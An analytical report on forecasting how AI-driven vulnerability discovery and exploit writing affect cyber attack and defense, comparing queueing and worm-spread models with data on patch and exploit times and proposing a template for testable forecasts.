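The reports' severity ratings don't help much in deciding which flaws to fix first. In an analysis that KIberblick relays, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A team gains little by fixing high and critical flaws first if nearly every flaw is rated that way.

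Some maintainers have responded by asking Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, which makes the flaws public before a fix exists. KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller AI search for flaws than Anthropic's and checks every result before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The projects and flaws differ from Anthropic's, so comparing the two searches doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

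### Patches that AI writes

AI can also add repair capacity. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its two-year AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The finalists' systems worked without human help to find and patch flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs. They found 54 planted flaws, patched 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the projects.

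Patching is faster where companies repair their own code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is about 700 a week, around 30 times the rate at which maintainers have patched the open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic says this is largely because a company can change its own code at once, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The two groups of flaws may also differ in how hard they are to fix.

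Anthropic already sends proposed fixes to open-source maintainers. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy promises a candidate patch when its tools produce one, and *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the new service does the same. Still, only 12% of reported flaws have a known patch. Anthropic has not published the share of reports that included a candidate patch, but writing the first draft is probably not the main obstacle for most of these projects.

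The slowest step in a process sets its capacity. Suppose a project can write 20 patches a week and review 25. If AI raises the number it can write to 200, the project still releases at most 25. With 24 new flaws a week, the increase from 20 to 25 keeps the backlog from growing indefinitely, but patches still spend an average of seven days in review. Any further improvement has to come from faster review or fewer flaws.

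For some owners, installation is the slowest step. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey of 150 operators of industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed patches monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many worried about stopping their machines. More AI-written patches wouldn't remove either obstacle.

In 2026, Mosk and Lbath and colleagues found steady repair times, which is evidence against a general breakdown. If makers in general were at the limit of their capacity, a doubling of disclosures should have lengthened repair times considerably. But a study of completed fixes can miss a growing backlog, because unfixed flaws have no fix date yet.

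### When both sides speed up

Yun and colleagues add attackers to the queue model. A flaw leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers first exploit it, whichever happens sooner. Defenders repair flaws at a fixed rate, but attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open.

Extra repair capacity greatly reduces the number of exploits in this model. In an example with 100 new flaws per unit of time, a repair rate of 100 led to 6.79 exploits per unit of time. Doubling the repair rate cut that to 0.29.

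The AI example starts with an overloaded defender, who faces five new flaws per unit of time and can patch half of them. Yun and colleagues then multiply the rates by four, first on both sides and then with patching unchanged. The last column of the table is a simple check. In a steady state, flaws must leave as fast as they arrive, so the rate of exploits must be at least the rate of new flaws minus the rate of patches.

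| Scenario | New flaws | Repair rate | Published exploits | Smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| Both sides four times faster | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| Discovery and attack four times faster | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The published exploit rates are too low for the stated inputs, by about a fifth in the first two rows and a quarter in the third. The corrected rates follow the same pattern. Speeding up everything fourfold produces four times as many exploits, and speeding up only discovery and attack produces seven times as many, compared with the published 6.4.

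When both sides speed up, the backlog and the share of flaws that attackers exploit stay the same, as in the simpler race between two delays, but four times as many flaws arrive. The result therefore depends on AI causing a lasting increase in the number of flaws rather than finding existing ones sooner.

The result also depends on counting each flaw as finished once attackers have exploited it. A real flaw stays open to other attackers until somebody patches it. Yun and colleagues write that their conclusions would hold if exploited flaws stayed in the queue, but not all of them would in this example. With twice as many flaws arriving as the team can patch, the backlog would then grow without limit, and it would grow four times as fast after the speedup.

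The better-supported part of the work concerns developers' repair times, which have a heavy tail, meaning that very long delays are more common than an exponential curve predicts. The data come from ARVO, a collection of flaws that Google's automated testing service found in open-source software between 2016 and 2024. Yun and colleagues prove that if the tail is heavy enough, the backlog of open flaws has long memory. If developers start on each flaw as soon as it is found, the correlation between today's backlog and the backlog h days from now equals the share of today's open flaws that will still be open then.

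Suppose the average repair takes 30 days. If repair times are exponential, 0.25% of the flaws open today would still be open after 180 days. If the share of flaws unrepaired t days after discovery instead follows (1 + t/15)^−1.5, a heavy-tailed curve with the same average, 28% of the flaws open today would still be open. A surge in discoveries can therefore affect the backlog for years, and a forecaster who sees a few quiet months can badly misjudge its usual level.

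Yun and colleagues also tested a program that learns when to put more effort into patching. With the same total repair budget, it reduced the average number of open flaws from 268 to 147 in a simulation based on the ARVO arrivals. The gain comes from fixing flaws sooner after a surge. The simulation treats all flaws as equally hard to fix and lets the defender shift more effort between periods than a volunteer project usually could.

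### A backlog that helps an attacker spread

A company's unpatched flaws let attackers in and also help them move from one system to the next. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models both effects together. The model starts with a pool of undiscovered flaws, which new code adds to. AI finds a larger share of the pool each week, and the real flaws among its findings join a repair queue with limited capacity. When too many arrive, staff also get worse at deciding which to fix first.

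If new code keeps adding flaws at the same rate, faster discovery raises the number found each week only temporarily. Suppose a company has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, adds 10 a week in new code and finds 1% of the undiscovered flaws each week, which is also 10. If AI makes discovery four times faster, the company finds 40 in the first week. The number of undiscovered flaws then shrinks until it reaches 250, and 4% of 250 is again 10 a week. The effects of the temporary surge may still last a long time.

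| Repair capacity per week | Largest backlog | Time until the backlog is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | About 565 flaws | About 7 years |
| 20 | About 225 flaws | About 16 months |
| 40 | None | No backlog forms |

The company that can make 12 repairs a week can comfortably handle the normal flow before and after the surge, but it takes seven years to recover because it has only two repairs a week to spare. In this model, temporary repair staff would help far more during the surge than the same number added later.

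Faghani then represents the company as a network of systems. An attacker who controls one system can move to another more easily if the connection between them is strong, if there are few barriers on it and if the target has many unpatched flaws. For a fixed backlog, the attack dies out if

K < c

This is the same condition as in the two-factor worm model. The rate at which defenders clean or isolate compromised systems is again c, but K now depends on the backlog. In Faghani's notation, K is a factor for the overall strength of spread multiplied by the network's spectral radius, which measures how strongly the connections as a whole amplify an attack.

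Suppose all systems are alike, each compromised system would break into one other system a day if every target were fully vulnerable, and defenders isolate a compromised system after two days on average, so c is 0.5 per day. With Faghani's formula for the effect of the backlog, at its standard setting, K is 0.42 per day when each system has one unpatched flaw, so the attack dies out, and 0.67 when each has two, so it spreads. Segmentation, which puts barriers between parts of a network, can also keep K below c. If it cuts the strength of every connection by 60%, K can't exceed 0.4 however large the backlog becomes.

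The paper simulates a network of 260 systems, dominated by a few highly connected ones, with flaws discovered eight times faster than normal. In this simulation, faster repair alone reduces the spread more than segmentation does, although the abstract says segmentation can be more effective in such networks.

| Change | Average backlog per system | Risk score | Size of the largest compromised group |
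|---|---|---|---|
| Repair capacity doubled | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Connections weakened by 60% | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.548 |

The risk score adds up the compromised systems, weighted by their importance. Doubling repair capacity lowers it much more than segmentation does, and adding segmentation to doubled repair improves it only slightly. The largest compromised group had a size of 0.838 without either change. Segmentation reduced that size by about 6%, and doubled repair reduced it by 30%. Doubling a repair team and weakening connections by 60% could have very different costs, so these figures don't show which measure is the better investment.

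The simulation probably favors repair because most break-ins come directly from outside. Attackers control a fifth of the systems, weighted by importance, within about two of the 70 time steps, which leaves little time for break-ins to spread. Weakening the connections between systems can't stop an attacker who gets into each one separately, while a smaller backlog makes both direct break-ins and spread harder.

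The simulation's published update rule also allows the chance that a system is compromised to rise but never fall, so defenders never clean compromised systems. The threshold condition depends entirely on cleaning, so the simulation cannot confirm it. Segmentation might do better in a version where defenders recover systems. Faghani describes the results as a qualitative check of the model's behavior, based on synthetic data.

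### When attackers attract attackers

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* models a flaw from the moment a programmer creates it. Once defenders discover the flaw, it waits in a queue for repair. Meanwhile, attackers find it, and each active attacker draws in others, as happens when exploits circulate. An attacker leaves after one successful exploit. The model counts the exploits that occur before the patch is finished.

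The number of attackers on an unpatched flaw grows as exp(kt), where k is, as before, the rate of attraction minus the rate of departure. The chance that defenders have still not discovered the flaw falls as exp(−discovery rate × t). If k is larger than the discovery rate, the attackers multiply faster than undiscovered flaws disappear, and the average number of exploits per flaw has no upper limit. The same happens if k is larger than the spare repair capacity. The average is finite only if both of these hold:

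- k is less than the defenders' discovery rate
- k is less than the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear

The paper's numerical example starts just inside the safe region. The researchers then double the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, and the rates at which defenders find and repair flaws. They don't change the number of new flaws or how quickly each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves. The last two rows of the table apply the paper's formula to other ways of doubling.

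| Scenario | Attacker growth k | Discovery rate | Spare repair capacity | Exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| The paper's doubling | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No limit |
| Each attacker also exploits twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| New flaws also appear twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

In the paper's doubling scenario, repair capacity becomes ample. Discovery only doubles, while k almost quadruples because the rate at which attackers leave stays the same. Defenders who pay for faster patching but neglect discovery would get little protection in this case.

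The other rows show how much the conclusion depends on which rates AI changes. If each attacker also works twice as fast, attackers leave sooner and attract fewer others, so exploits per flaw fall to about a fifth of the starting value. If every rate doubles, each flaw gets 34 exploits again, but twice as many flaws appear. Yun and colleagues' fourfold speedup gives the same result.

The average is unlimited because a few flaws stay open for a very long time while the number of attackers in the model keeps growing, not because a typical flaw attracts endless attacks. Real attackers eventually run out of people, victims or interest. In the paper's second version of the model, each attacker's pull on others fades with time, and the average stays finite. Fading interest seems more realistic for most flaws, but the model is still useful as a warning about the region near the limit. Raising k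 from 0.15 to 0.19 at the starting point, with everything else fixed, raises exploits per flaw from 34 to 223.

The paper also calculates how best to divide a fixed budget between faster discovery and faster repair. The best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity. At the starting point, this split lowers exploits per flaw only from 34 to 30. The calculation assumes that a unit of discovery speed costs as much as a unit of repair speed, but the dashboard figures suggest that AI has made discovery much cheaper than repair.

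### Which inputs come from data

All three models limit how much defenders can repair, but they disagree about where flaws come from and what attackers do.

| Model | Supply of flaws | Attackers | Inputs fitted to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | A steady flow, which AI multiplies | Exploits rise with the number of open flaws | Arrivals, repair times and repair capacity |
| Faghani | A hidden pool, which new code refills | Break-ins rise with the backlog and then spread | None |
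| *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* | A steady flow that defenders find after a delay | Each attacker attracts others | None |

The supply of flaws matters most for a long-range forecast. In Yun and colleagues' AI example, faster discovery permanently increases that supply. In Faghani's model, the increase is temporary. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, faster discovery only moves each flaw into the repair queue sooner. The 2026 figures do not yet show whether the actual increase is temporary or permanent. If AI is working through flaws that had accumulated for years, reports of flaws in a heavily scanned program such as Firefox should eventually decline. If AI also leads companies to write much more code, the supply could stay high.

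Forecasters can measure repair capacity. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, estimated the number of people working on flaws and their total capacity from the dates flaws arrived and left. They tested the method on ARVO and on a global logistics company's ticket records, and report an accuracy of 91–96%. A company could therefore estimate its spare capacity from records it already keeps. It would need separate estimates for different periods, since staffing and arrivals change.

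There is no comparable data on attacks. ARVO does not record exploits, so Yun and colleagues chose the exploit rate in their AI example, and the figures from 2.06 to 13.23 are not estimates of real attacks. Calculating the threshold in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* requires the rate at which one attacker attracts others, which nobody has measured across many flaws. GreyNoise's record of the PaperCut campaign does not provide this rate because one attacker's progress does not show how many others followed.

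The three models also stop at the repair and have no separate patch diffusion curve. That is reasonable for a software maker's forecast, but a forecast for its customers also has to add the installation delay, as Lohn and Jackson's model does. With an average of seven days in the maker's queue and a P of 30 days for installation, a publicly known flaw stays open for an average of 37 days. If the maker can repair 20 flaws a week and new flaws rise from 19 to 19.8 a week, that average rises to 65 days, even though customers install patches as quickly as before.

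## What the models imply for forecasts of attack and defense

The forecasts depend on seven inputs, which AI has changed by very different amounts. The last column of the table gives the percentage change in exposure when an input changes by 1%, where the simple race formula can be used to calculate it. These figures assume that E is 30 days and that P is 7 days for fast patchers and 144 days for slow ones.

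| Input | Measured effect of AI | Strength of the evidence | How strongly the outcome responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exploit time E | Hours instead of weeks for many flaws in tests; no clear change in the timing of first attacks | Strong for tests, weak for real attacks | 0.17% for slow patchers, 0.81% for fast ones |
| Exploited share q | Roughly flat near 0.25%, while the number of exploited flaws rose about 70% | Good for the counts, poor for AI's part in them | 1% |
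| Mean patch time P | No improvement; Verizon's median rose from 32 to 43 days in 2025 | Good up to late 2025, thin since | 1.17% for slow patchers, 1.81% for fast ones |
| Discovery rate | New public records more than doubled in 2026 | Good for the count, poor for AI's part in it | 1% while repair keeps up, far more when it doesn't |
| Repair capacity | Large gains for companies that fix their own code, small ones for volunteers | Mixed | Very strong near the limit, weak elsewhere |
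| Growth rate K | One laboratory worm, which doubled in about 30 hours | Weak | Exponential during a worm outbreak, none otherwise |
| Attacker's cost per target | Under $3 to reproduce a published flaw; one attacker breached 440 servers in 31 hours | Good for exploits, weak for whole attacks | Unknown, possibly the strongest |

AI has changed E the most, at least in tests. Halstead and Righetti relay Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 flaws disclosed in the core of Windows over two months, the first within 31 minutes of the patch. On a set of Firefox flaws, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, up from two in several hundred attempts by an earlier Claude model.

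The next table shows how changes of roughly the observed size affect an owner's total exposure. Each figure is a multiple of the earlier exposure, and E stays at 30 days in the last two rows.

| Change | P = 7 days | P = 30 days | P = 144 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| E falls from 30 days to 1 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| E falls from 9 days to 6 hours | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Attackers exploit 70% more flaws | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
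| P rises by a third | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Starting from an E of 30 days probably exaggerates AI's effect, because many attackers were fast before capable agents existed. Rapid7 found that attackers exploited 56% of the notable 2022 flaws it studied within a week, which implies an E of about nine days if exploit times follow an exponential distribution. Reducing E from nine days to six hours adds only 30% to the exposure of an owner with a P of 30 days.

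For owners who take a month or more to patch, the number of exploited flaws matters most, then P, then E. For owners who patch within a week, E matters most. Repair capacity matters more than all three for a software project that is already close to its limit, since a 10% increase in incoming flaws can make the wait for a repair ten times as long. K matters only if somebody releases a worm.

Patching deadlines still help when E is short. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay published by the investment firm a16z, relays the view of Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, that deadlines of a week or a month assume a pause before attacks that has disappeared. Moses is right that attackers no longer wait, but with an E of one day, an owner who cuts P from 30 days to 7 reduces exposure from 29 days to 6.

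### How many flaws are left to find

Forecasts for the long run disagree mainly about the supply of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They treat the attacker's expected success as a function of the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's investment, D. One of their two measures of the balance is

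D / (the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success)

The ease of attack can be measured by dividing the defender's spending by the amount an attacker needs to overcome it. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, the measure is one third, and a higher value means easier attacks. In models of land invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment on both sides favors offense while investment is low and defense once it is high. This pattern is called offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, extra investment helps attackers find places the defender has not covered, but eventually the defender covers nearly everything.

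Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently with equal success. Attackers hold a flaw secretly if they have found it and defenders have not.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers know | Flaws defenders patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

More searching by both sides helps attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. But defenders also release far more patches, and each patch can reveal its flaw to attackers. As secret flaws become scarce, attackers' opportunities shift to machines whose owners have not installed the patches, so P and E matter more.

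Timothée Chauvin, a researcher at Epoch AI, expects defense to gain in the long run for similar reasons. AI can search far more code than people or older tools could, so defenders can hope to cover most of it for the first time. He guesses that Mythos and earlier methods have found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. He still expects 2026 and 2027 to be dangerous, because users install patches slowly and much equipment never gets any.

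Under his estimate, attackers could still hold many secret flaws. If both sides found 75% of the flaws independently, attackers would hold 19 secret flaws out of 100. If attackers found only 30%, because they lacked comparable models, they would hold seven or eight. More overlap between the two searches would reduce the number of secret flaws. If both sides used the same models and tended to find the same flaws, with a correlation of 0.6, the worst case in the table would fall from 25 secret flaws to 10. Halstead and Righetti think automation might increase the overlap, but that different models and instructions might reduce it.

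The example also assumes a fixed stock of flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* assumes that new ones keep arriving, and in its model, speeding up attackers and defenders equally can leave defenders worse off. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many flaws future code adds. That number falls if AI checks new programs before release and rises if companies use AI to write far more code without checking it.

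Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that attackers and defenders have too many goals for a single prediction of who will win. If AI made every kind of security work cheaper, defenders would save more because they spend more today, but attackers could use their savings to attack more often. He still expects AI to make software harder to attack overall, as long as defenders using AI can handle new flaws and methods as fast as they appear. In 2026 Mozilla met that condition, but most of the volunteer projects on Anthropic's dashboard did not.

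Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay from April 2026, lists five unknowns instead of a prediction:

- how well AI finds flaws in software whose source code is secret
- how good AI becomes at writing secure code
- how quickly AI can produce reliable patches, and how quickly customers can install them
- how plentiful and how hard to find the remaining flaws are, and how well attackers coordinate
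- whether defenders can trust their own AI agents, which attackers may manipulate

The best agent in *CyberBinGym* located most flaws without the source code but exploited few of them, which partly answers the first question. None of E, P, q and K represents the last one, so a forecast could miss a failure of the defenders' own tools even if all four values were correct.

### How fast installation can get

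P matters most in forecasts for the next year or two. Halstead and Righetti expect a more capable model to raise the risk of worms for two weeks to three months after its release, unless governments or companies act to speed up patching. They think defenders could start to benefit after about 6 to 12 months, as software that AI checked before release replaces older versions. They base that estimate on Apple and Google releasing a new operating system about once a year.

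The short-term part depends on their assumption that owners of widely used software install 90% of patches within half a month to three months. If patching follows an exponential curve, P is about 6 days at the faster rate and 40 days at the slower one. With an E of one day, exposure is about 5 days or 39 days. Recent company data look worse than even the slower rate, since 20.6% of Qualys' cases were still open after 91 days.

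Equipment that runs for decades does not fit the yearly replacement cycle. Ezra and Zhang (2026) point out in a second a16z essay, *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed*, that US power grid rules allow 35 days to evaluate a patch and another 35 to apply it. These rules give forecasters a documented limit for a sector with no published patch diffusion curve. If owners install patches evenly over the 70 days, the fixed-cycle formula gives an average exposure of 11 days when the exploit takes 30 days and 34 days when it takes one. Owners who use the full 70 days would be exposed for 40 and 69 days, respectively.

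These figures may overstate the danger. Dragos, an industrial security company, judged that only 2% of industrial flaws in 2025 needed immediate action. But about a quarter of that year's industrial security notices came with neither a patch nor any other protection, and for those flaws P has no finite value.

The proposed remedies follow from these views of P. Lohn wants governments to fund live patching, which updates a system without restarting it, because downtime is one of the main reasons owners delay patching. Schneier imagines AI testing each patch on a copy of the customer's network, and says that if this doesn't work, attackers will still have time to exploit flaws before they are patched. Ezra and Zhang doubt that P can fall far enough and recommend defenses placed outside the machines. Their firm invests in technology companies and their essay presents these defenses as business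 opportunities, so they have a financial interest in that conclusion. Their argument is still persuasive for machines that will never get a patch.

A low average P also doesn't guarantee that any one organization is safe. Murphy and Stone describe how Equifax, the US credit reporting company, patched a flaw within days of its announcement in March 2017 but missed one old web application. Attackers got in 68 days after the announcement and stole records on about 148 million Americans.

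### Which organizations become worth attacking

Murphy and Stone call organizations with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge". These organizations could neglect security while skilled attackers were scarce, so the attacker's cost per target is the deciding input. An attack for money makes sense when

chance of success × payoff > cost

If an attack takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time and succeeds 5% of the time, the attacker needs a payoff above $100,000 to profit on average. If AI agents cut the cost to $50, any payoff above $1,000 is enough. How many more organizations this puts at risk depends on how payoffs are distributed. If each tenfold drop in the required payoff makes ten times as many organizations worth attacking, the total rises 100-fold. If the number grows only with the square root of the drop, it rises 10-fold. Both increases are far larger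 than the effect of a shorter E on a slow patcher in the race formula.

Nobody has measured the distribution of payoffs, and criminals also need people to negotiate ransoms and move money. The PaperCut attacker didn't follow up on every break-in, so human attention still limited the attack, but at a much later stage than before.

Ezra and Zhang reach a similar conclusion about small organizations. They also point to two large incidents in the fall of 2026 in which attackers needed no new flaw, so a forecast that changed only E would have missed both. One was a series of attacks on supermarket refrigeration, mostly through controllers that no longer receive updates and whose weaknesses had been public for months. The other was the Binance theft, which went through one engineer's laptop.

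### Outbreaks without collapse

Ezra and Zhang expect outbreaks like those of the 2003 worm era and WannaCry in 2017, but not a failure of the internet or the power grid. They think the worst damage will be to systems that owners can't update quickly and to the few targets where a single break-in is worth billions. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) also expects widespread flaws to become the main cause of incidents again, replacing quiet, targeted intrusions.

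A forecast of an "outbreak" depends heavily on whether the word means a worm or a campaign like the one against PaperCut. A worm's damage depends on K and on how often somebody releases one, and a campaign's damage depends on the length of the target list. Halstead and Righetti surveyed forecasters about worms. The median cybersecurity expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at about 12% without further AI progress, and at 41% if AI let many moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits. For people with strong forecasting records, the figures were about 5% and 15%.

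If those yearly chances stayed constant, the chance of at least one such worm in five years would be 93% using the experts' higher figure and 56% using the forecasters'. The historical rate is closer to the lower figures. Since 2009, two worms have caused at least $1 billion of damage, a rate of about 13% a year, and only one of them reached $10 billion.

Halstead and Righetti also give a reason to expect damage short of collapse. They put the upper bound for one worm's damage at about $150 billion, about 15 times that of NotPetya. They base this partly on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's of London in which a severe worm infects 2–4% of the world's computers. But those scenarios assume delivery by email, so a worm that needs no action from users might spread further.

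### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2008 Brumley and colleagues advised defenders to assume that anyone with a patch also had an exploit. This was close to right about what skilled people could do, but about 15 years early as a forecast of attacks. The average time to exploit reported by Mandiant was still 63 days in 2018–2019 and did not fall to five days until 2023.

Qualys' half-life for 2008 gives a P of 43 days. Exposure is then 42 days if E is one day, but 17 days if E is 63 days, a later Mandiant figure used here as a rough stand-in. A forecaster who took the warning literally would have overestimated exposure by a factor of 2.4 for each exploited flaw. Assuming that attackers would exploit every flaw would have been a much larger mistake, since Jacobs and colleagues found that 5.5% of flaws published in the following decade were exploited.

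Lohn and Jackson's 2022 scenarios have no dates or probabilities, so events can only show which one came closest. For flaws that attackers use, the median time to exploit has reached zero, which resembles the scenario with instant exploits. The time to write patches has hardly changed. Patch installation has become faster on company computers but not on much of the equipment at the network's edge.

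In the model's baseline, 37% of machines are exploitable on day 100. If exploits are instant and patches are installed five times faster, 15% are. Qualys' cases and CrowdSec's attack times give 18–21% on day 91, which is closer to the second scenario. The comparison is rough because the recent data cover only flaws that attackers used and companies that pay for scans. Still, it supports Lohn and Jackson's advice to work on patch installation before patch writing.

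Other forecasts underestimated how fast the technology would advance. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, which ended in January 2026, the median expert expected elite exploits in 2031, and within months Mythos made that date look late. Ezra and Zhang describe the opposite mistake, overestimating harm. People feared in 2003 that Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits, would arm every amateur, and in 2009 that the search engine Shodan would expose every connected machine, but the internet survived both.

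Their explanation is that Metasploit made existing exploits easy to use, but writing new ones, choosing targets and running attacks still took a lot of work. Defenses improved at the same time. Microsoft stopped adding features to Windows for two months to work on security and later released an update that turned on a firewall by default. One company could protect a large share of the world's computers this way. Today's exposed machines come from thousands of vendors and include millions of unsupported installations, so no single vendor can do the same.

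These few cases suggest that forecasters have tended to expect new attack abilities too late and widespread damage too soon. They usually made the second error because they looked at one input that had changed and ignored the others.

### Objections to the alarming forecasts

Attackers use very few new flaws (q is near 0.25%), so most are harmless in practice. Chauvin, quoted by Ezra and Zhang, attributes most of the gap between new and exploited flaws to attackers "not having enough time to exploit all the vulnerabilities". His explanation implies that cheap AI labor should raise q, but it has not yet done so.

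Exposure can still be high when q is low. Google's count of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month to about 18. Suppose one exploited flaw in 50 affects a given machine, P is 30 days, and the flaws are independent. At the old rate, with an E of 30 days, the machine is open to at least one of them 10% of the time. At the new rate, it is open 16% of the time with the same E and 29% with an E of one day. The objection is valid against forecasts that multiply the total number of published flaws by the exposure from an exploited one.

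Even attackers with good exploits may limit the damage they cause so that governments don't pursue them. Worms are also a poor way to make money. According to Murphy and Stone, WannaCry's victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, while economic losses exceeded $4 billion.

One argument against relying on attackers' restraint is that each attacker would have to predict the damage, and cheaper attacks bring in more people who would all have to hold back. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, in 2021 later said they had not meant to cause fuel shortages. AI may also remove clues that investigators use to identify attackers, such as working hours and reused code, so fewer people may fear punishment. The argument is strong, but it doesn't establish how often people will release worms, so a forecaster should use a wide range for that rate.

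**Unpatched systems may still have other defenses,** such as firewalls, antivirus software or barriers inside the network. Halstead and Righetti cite Microsoft's statement that no Windows 10 users were known to have been infected by WannaCry. The company attributes this partly to such protections.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) expresses the effect as a formula. An attacker has to get past every layer on one route but needs only one route that works:

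chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − chance of passing all layers)^(number of routes)

If an attacker passes each of three layers 10% of the time, a single route works 0.1% of the time. With 100 such routes, the chance of a breach is 9.5%. If AI doubles the chance of passing each layer to 20%, the chance of a breach rises to 55%. Adding a fourth layer of the same strength lowers it to 15%, and a fifth to 3%. The Alliance describes its numbers as illustrations. The formula also assumes that layers fail independently, but a stolen administrator password can open several at once.

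The formula explains how attackers and defenders can both claim a natural advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the longer paper behind Lohn's brief, includes the arguments that attackers need only one success and that they must penetrate all defenses. Both are true, though they seem to conflict, because an attacker needs only one successful route but must get through every layer along it.

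In October 2026, hosting companies blocked attacks before they reached some unpatched PHP servers, but between 2.6 and 4.4 million PHP installations had no such protection, according to Ezra and Zhang. Organizations that patch slowly often lack other defenses too. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication. A forecast should therefore not assume that other defenses reduce risk by the same amount for every organization.

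**Defenders often speed up after an attack.** In 2021, while attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server, owners patched 80% of servers within 10 days of the patch and more than 92% within 23. The first figure implies a P of about six days. If P fell from 30 days to six while E fell from 30 days to one, exposure would still drop from 15 days to about five.

But owners can respond only after they learn of the attack, and both the PaperCut campaign and Code Red's main outbreak lasted less than two days. Emergency patching also takes staff away from other flaws, and few teams could treat 18 exploited flaws a month as emergencies. A faster response is more likely to limit later attacks on the same flaw than to prevent the first wave. Over several years the effect may be larger, since Halstead and Righetti credit the early worms with prompting the security improvements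 that made later ones rare.

### Writing a forecast that events can test

Many current forecasts would be hard to score. *The internet's Wuhan moment* (Azhar, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the network company Cloudflare, as expecting a couple of years in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling". Azhar agrees, and expects the internet that follows to be safer but less open. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says AI's boosters and critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a way of life. These forecasts may well be true, but we couldn't confirm or refute them by counting attacks or patches.

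A testable forecast states a quantity, a population, a date and a range. The population needs the most care. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five levels for measuring the balance between attack and defense, from a single system under threat, through one attacker against one defender, to all of cyberspace. Defenders can gain at one level while losing at another.

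The same problem affects patch times. For flaws that attackers already use, Qualys reports a median of nine days and Verizon reports 43 days. Moody's, the credit rating company, found a median of 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). A forecast that "the median patch time will be under 60 days next year" would already be true in the first two data sets and false in the third.

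Halstead and Righetti's survey question is a good template because it specifies an event, a minimum amount of damage and a year. Its weakness is that the higher probabilities are conditional on AI meeting their elite-exploit standard. They don't think AI has met it, so only the unconditional probabilities can be scored when 2026 ends. Forecasters who attach a condition should specify who decides whether it has been met.

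The table below is a template filled in with a forecast based on Qualys' data. As before, a case is one exploited flaw on one machine.

| Element | Worked forecast |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of cases still open 28 days after CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| Population | Flaws that CISA lists from November 2026 to October 2027, on machines that Qualys' customers scan |
| Date | Qualys' first report that covers the whole period; void if none appears by the end of 2028 |
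| Central estimate | 35% |
| Range | 80% chance of a value between 20% and 50% |
| Yes-or-no version | 34% chance that the share is above 40% |

Attackers already have an exploit for every listed flaw, so the open share on day 28 equals the exploitable fraction that day, and the forecaster needs no separate estimate of E.

The central estimate is the latest value, 35.0%, for the year that ended in October 2025. The share had changed by −9.8, −7.8 and +8.0 percentage points in the years before, so a typical yearly change is about 8.6 points. If yearly changes are independent, the typical change over the two-year forecast period is 8.6 × √2, or about 12 points. Multiplying by 1.28 gives an 80% range of about 15 points on either side of the central estimate.

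Three changes are a small sample, so the true range could be wider. The growing number of flaws should raise the share, while CISA's new directive and AI repair tools should lower it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to justify moving the center of the range.

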